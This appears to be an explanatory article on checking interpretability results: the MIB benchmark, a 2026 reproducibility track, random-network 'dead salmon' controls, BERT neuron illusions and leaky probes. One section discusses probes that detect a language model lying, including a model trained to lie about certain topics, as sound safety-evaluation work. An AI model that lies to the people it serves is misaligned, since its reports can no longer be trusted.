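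None of the three circuit papers has an author at an AI laboratory, so the competition did not attract the organisations where much of mechanistic interpretability began. All three, however, build on attribution patching, which originated at Anthropic, or compare their methods with it.

Outside the competition, at least two more papers have used MIB to test new methods of finding circuits, the gradient-based GIM and RelP. Including the Munich, Haifa and Milan groups, at least five sets of researchers have used the benchmark to rank a method of their own. Of these, only the Munich group did so for causal variables. It is hard to tell from this count how common such use has become.

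Even among these users, gaps in the tables make comparison difficult. GIM has an average CPR of 2.13 over 11 combinations on the public test sets, while the average of four methods by Mondorf and colleagues has a CPR of 1.83 over three combinations on the private test sets. These two numbers don't show which method is better.

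## The 2026 reproducibility challenge

The 2025 shared task ranked new methods. For 2026 the BlackboxNLP organisers set up a special track in which people recheck results that others have already published. Participants pick a paper and test it in one or more of four ways, which BlackboxNLP lists on its page for the challenge:

- They strengthen the baselines, by tuning the original ones harder or adding trivial or more recent ones.
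- They take the original code and remove parts of the method to see which parts produce the result.
- They try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- They change the evaluation, for example by using another metric or asking people whether the explanations help them.

Papers can be up to six pages long and go through double-blind review. The call asks for controls such as random baselines and for effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. Negative results are welcome in all four categories. The organisers say that they want to enrich earlier work without questioning its validity, although a failed replication does question it. They are running the challenge partly because narrow studies of this kind are hard to publish. Submissions closed on 31 July according to the challenge page, or on 30 July according to BlackboxNLP's announcement on the ACL website.

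Two of the seven works cited on the challenge page are LessWrong posts. One, by Wes Gurnee, is about errors in how sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. The other, which Neel Nanda co-wrote, finds that activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) are hard to use. A few years earlier, NLP researchers could easily have missed both. The page also cites, as an encouraging example, a paper on steering with sparse autoencoders by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, three of the workshop's eight organisers.

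### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. If you test 10,000 places at a 5% threshold, you should expect about 500 to pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

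Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. By a "dead salmon" they mean a case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The obvious test subject is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They collect examples for most of the methods that researchers use on language models:

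- Saliency maps can look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights.
- Probes can recover information with high accuracy from randomised activations.
- Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in random Transformers.
- Searches for circuits find many incompatible ones in toy networks, including random ones.
- Flexible featurizers can match a random network to an algorithm.

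Méloux and colleagues also ran a small example of their own. They put 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over the words, and tested whether the averages correlated with the review being positive. Many of the correlations were significant at the 5% level because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons. A simple probe on the same activations also did better than guessing.

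The correlations are false positives like those in the original dead salmon study, and correcting for multiple comparisons would remove them. The probe, however, really can tell "awful" from "superb", and would do so on new reviews, because the activations still hold the identity of the words, as in Zhang and Bowman's 2018 study of untrained networks. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

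### The proposed test

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks. Let *T* be the score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes it once for the trained network and once for each of *B* randomised copies, and then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 copies reaches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies it is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A small *p* means that an untrained network would rarely score this high.

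They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random, untrained copies for each. The first task was classifying sentiment in 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the untrained copies. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 untrained copies did as well as the trained network at each layer. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

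The second task was part-of-speech tagging, where only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The third concerned the claim that language models represent geography. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time they kept the model's learned word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. The improvement was modest even though the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, which is a good reason for the track's organisers to ask for effect sizes.

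Méloux and colleagues write that 20 random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but this holds only for a single test. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Reaching that takes at least 239 copies, so their own 100 would not be enough. A solution that needs fewer copies is to use the best layer's score as *T* and compare it with the best layer's score in each random copy.

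### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues consider random-network tests a low bar. Their deeper worry is *non-identifiability*, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate it with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit keeps some components and sets the others to 0:

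| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest one doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Only the last two columns, where the researcher sets one component by hand, show that both belong in the circuit. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create the same problem in a real model, where nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

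Their general proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network. Its error is

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted by *e*)

where *e* is the explanation and *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Existing measures turn out to be special cases. If the questions are interchange interventions and *D* is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L*, so an accuracy of 65% is an error of 0.35. Researchers would state which questions they asked and which kinds of explanation they allowed, give the remaining error and its uncertainty, and test against random or altered networks. If several explanations fit, they would report all of them.

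Méloux and colleagues reject the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework. They argue that many of the improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies introduced one at a time. This is mostly right. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, but they are less convincing when they extend the same demands to engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness. A probe that reliably catches spam is useful even if a probe on a random network catches just as much, although the comparison would show that the trained network was unnecessary.

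### One neuron with three meanings

The track's call also mentions "interpretability illusions" in models like BERT. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known one. The researchers, all at Google, studied what single neurons in BERT's final layer represent, using the common method of reading the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly.

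Neuron 221 responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different datasets. In a collection of Quora questions, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a song-title neuron.

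Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia and the novels. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set:

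| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Arbitrary directions, shown in the middle row, looked just as meaningful as neurons, so comparing only the first and last rows is not enough to show that neurons have meanings. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

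Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. People are also good at seeing patterns. One annotator found an average of 1.6 per set, while another found only 0.56. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most extreme 10% of the Quora questions, so unusual sentences do not fully explain it.

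For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. Reading a neuron's top ten sentences is a poor way to find such trends, so the study does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless.

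Sparse autoencoder features usually get their labels in a similar way, and a language model now often writes them. In one example in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), five samples of text for the same feature led to descriptions ranging from "biographical information, often including names" to "specific names, places, or technical terms". One score for these descriptions varied from −0.472 to 0.529. The sample of text evidently still affects the description and its score, though a single feature is weak evidence.

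The term "interpretability illusion" also has a second, more disputed meaning. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used it for cases where swapping a direction in activation space changes the output by activating a pathway other than the one under study. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet that definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Researchers who report an illusion in a track paper would have to specify which meaning they intend.

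### Probes that read the answer in the text

On its challenge page, BlackboxNLP warns about *textual leakage*, the concern that linear probes may exploit surface clues in the text. The warning concerns *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2025 study by Gerard Boxo and colleagues, but the citation number on the page belongs to the Othello paper by Nanda and colleagues, apparently by mistake.

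Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects lying. To get examples of lies, the researcher adds the instruction "answer dishonestly" to half of the prompts. The probe then separates lies from honest answers with 95% accuracy. It may be detecting an internal sign of deception, or only a trace of the word "dishonestly", which anyone could spot by reading the prompt.

The researcher can test the probe on lies that no instruction gives away, such as those from a model trained to lie about certain topics. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, most of the original result came from the text. This matters for safety because people want such probes for cases in which the text looks innocent. A random network would also be a useful first check, since its activations carry traces of the words it reads. If a probe on those activations also scores 95%, the data contain a giveaway.

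### Running the control on the Mary-and-John sentence

Take the claim that GPT-2 small's activation at "to" records whether the giver in the Mary-and-John sentence is named first or second. With invented numbers, a submission to the track could go like this:

1. Fix the sentences, the layer, the type of probe and its training settings in advance.
2. Train and test the probe on the real model. It scores 96%, where guessing would give 50%.
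3. Make 100 copies of GPT-2 small with new random weights. For each copy, collect the activations again and train a new probe in exactly the same way.
4. Count the copies that reach 96%, calculate *p*, and report the gap between 96% and the copies' average.

If the copies average 58% and none reaches 96%, *p* is 0.0099, the gap is 38 points, and the claim holds up. If they average 93% and seven of them reach 96%, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. The information is still in the activations, but there is no longer good evidence that training produced it. If the copies average 91% and the best reaches 95%, *p* is again 0.0099, but the gap is only five points. The model has learned something, but far less than "96% against 50%" suggests.

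This control randomises the network and keeps the labels, the reverse of a control task. It is harder to run on a circuit, because MIB's faithfulness score divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. A random network should score "Mary" and "John" about equally, so this gap is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. A researcher could instead measure how closely the circuit reproduces the network's whole output, or use a partly trained version of the model that has learned some English but not this task, if one exists. Finding equally small and equally faithful circuits in the control network would weaken the claim, because the method's success on the trained model would then be little evidence of what that model had learned.

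*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the settings of a circuit search on one model and one task, and compared how much the resulting circuits differed with how much random circuits of the same size would. The instability was 0.2746 for the circuits found and 0.4230 for the random ones, so the search does better than picking edges at random. Because the comparison used random circuits rather than a random network, it doesn't show that the search would find nothing in an untrained model.

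### What a leaderboard catches and what a recheck catches

Arad and colleagues say that keeping MIB's leaderboard open encourages reproducibility. It does so in the sense that anyone can score a method on the same data. The new track is about whether a finding holds when the data, the baselines or the measure change, and the two approaches catch different mistakes:

| Problem | Leaderboard such as MIB | Reproducibility study |
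|---|---|---|
| The method is worse than an older one | catches it, for every entry | catches it if the study includes the older one |
| The researchers tuned the method to the test data | catches it with private test data | catches it if the study uses new data |
| The result holds only for one kind of text or model | misses it outside the fixed tasks and models | can catch it |
| The method also "explains" a random network | misses it | catches it if someone runs the control |
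| The improvement comes from tuning, not from the new idea | misses it | can catch it by removing the new part |
| The metric rewards the wrong thing | misses it, and every entry benefits | can catch it with another metric |

MIB has a random baseline for circuits, but it picks random edges in a trained model, so a "dead salmon" (a finding that would also appear in an untrained model) could still score well on the leaderboard. A low score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the method may just be weak. To determine whether the 2025 entries with flexible featurizers had created their own variables instead of finding them in the model, researchers would need controls much closer to those the new track calls for.

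Reproducibility studies have weaknesses that a leaderboard doesn't. Volunteers choose which papers to check, and they will probably choose famous ones, or ones with working code. A failed replication may be the replicator's fault. Each study also tests one result by its own criteria, so ten studies can't be combined into a ranking. A leaderboard could sensibly combine the two approaches by also running every submitted method on a few randomised models and publishing both scores. This would take little extra compute for methods that need only a few passes through the model, but 100 repetitions of exact patching would take more than most groups have.

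### What has come of it so far

No accepted papers, findings or attendance figures from the track appear to be public. Kommersant's *Из России с оптимизацией* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on new training methods by Russian researchers, says that EMNLP ended in Budapest on 29 October but does not mention the workshop.

Studies of the kind the track wanted have appeared elsewhere, though nothing connects them with the track. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested a claim that a language model writing verse plans a word ahead and represents it in features at the line break. On open models, it reproduced the shape of the original curve showing where an intervention affects the result, but none of its probes detected the planned word at the line break. The models may have been too small, since the paper suggests looking for the full result in models with more than 2.6 billion parameters.

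The replication was difficult partly because the original study did not report how strongly its researchers steered the model or how probable the words were beforehand. It also published its figures as interactive graphics without the numbers. The replicators had to work out these settings themselves. They also warn about steering experiments in which the injected word itself can count as a success, because the model may only be repeating what the researcher put in.
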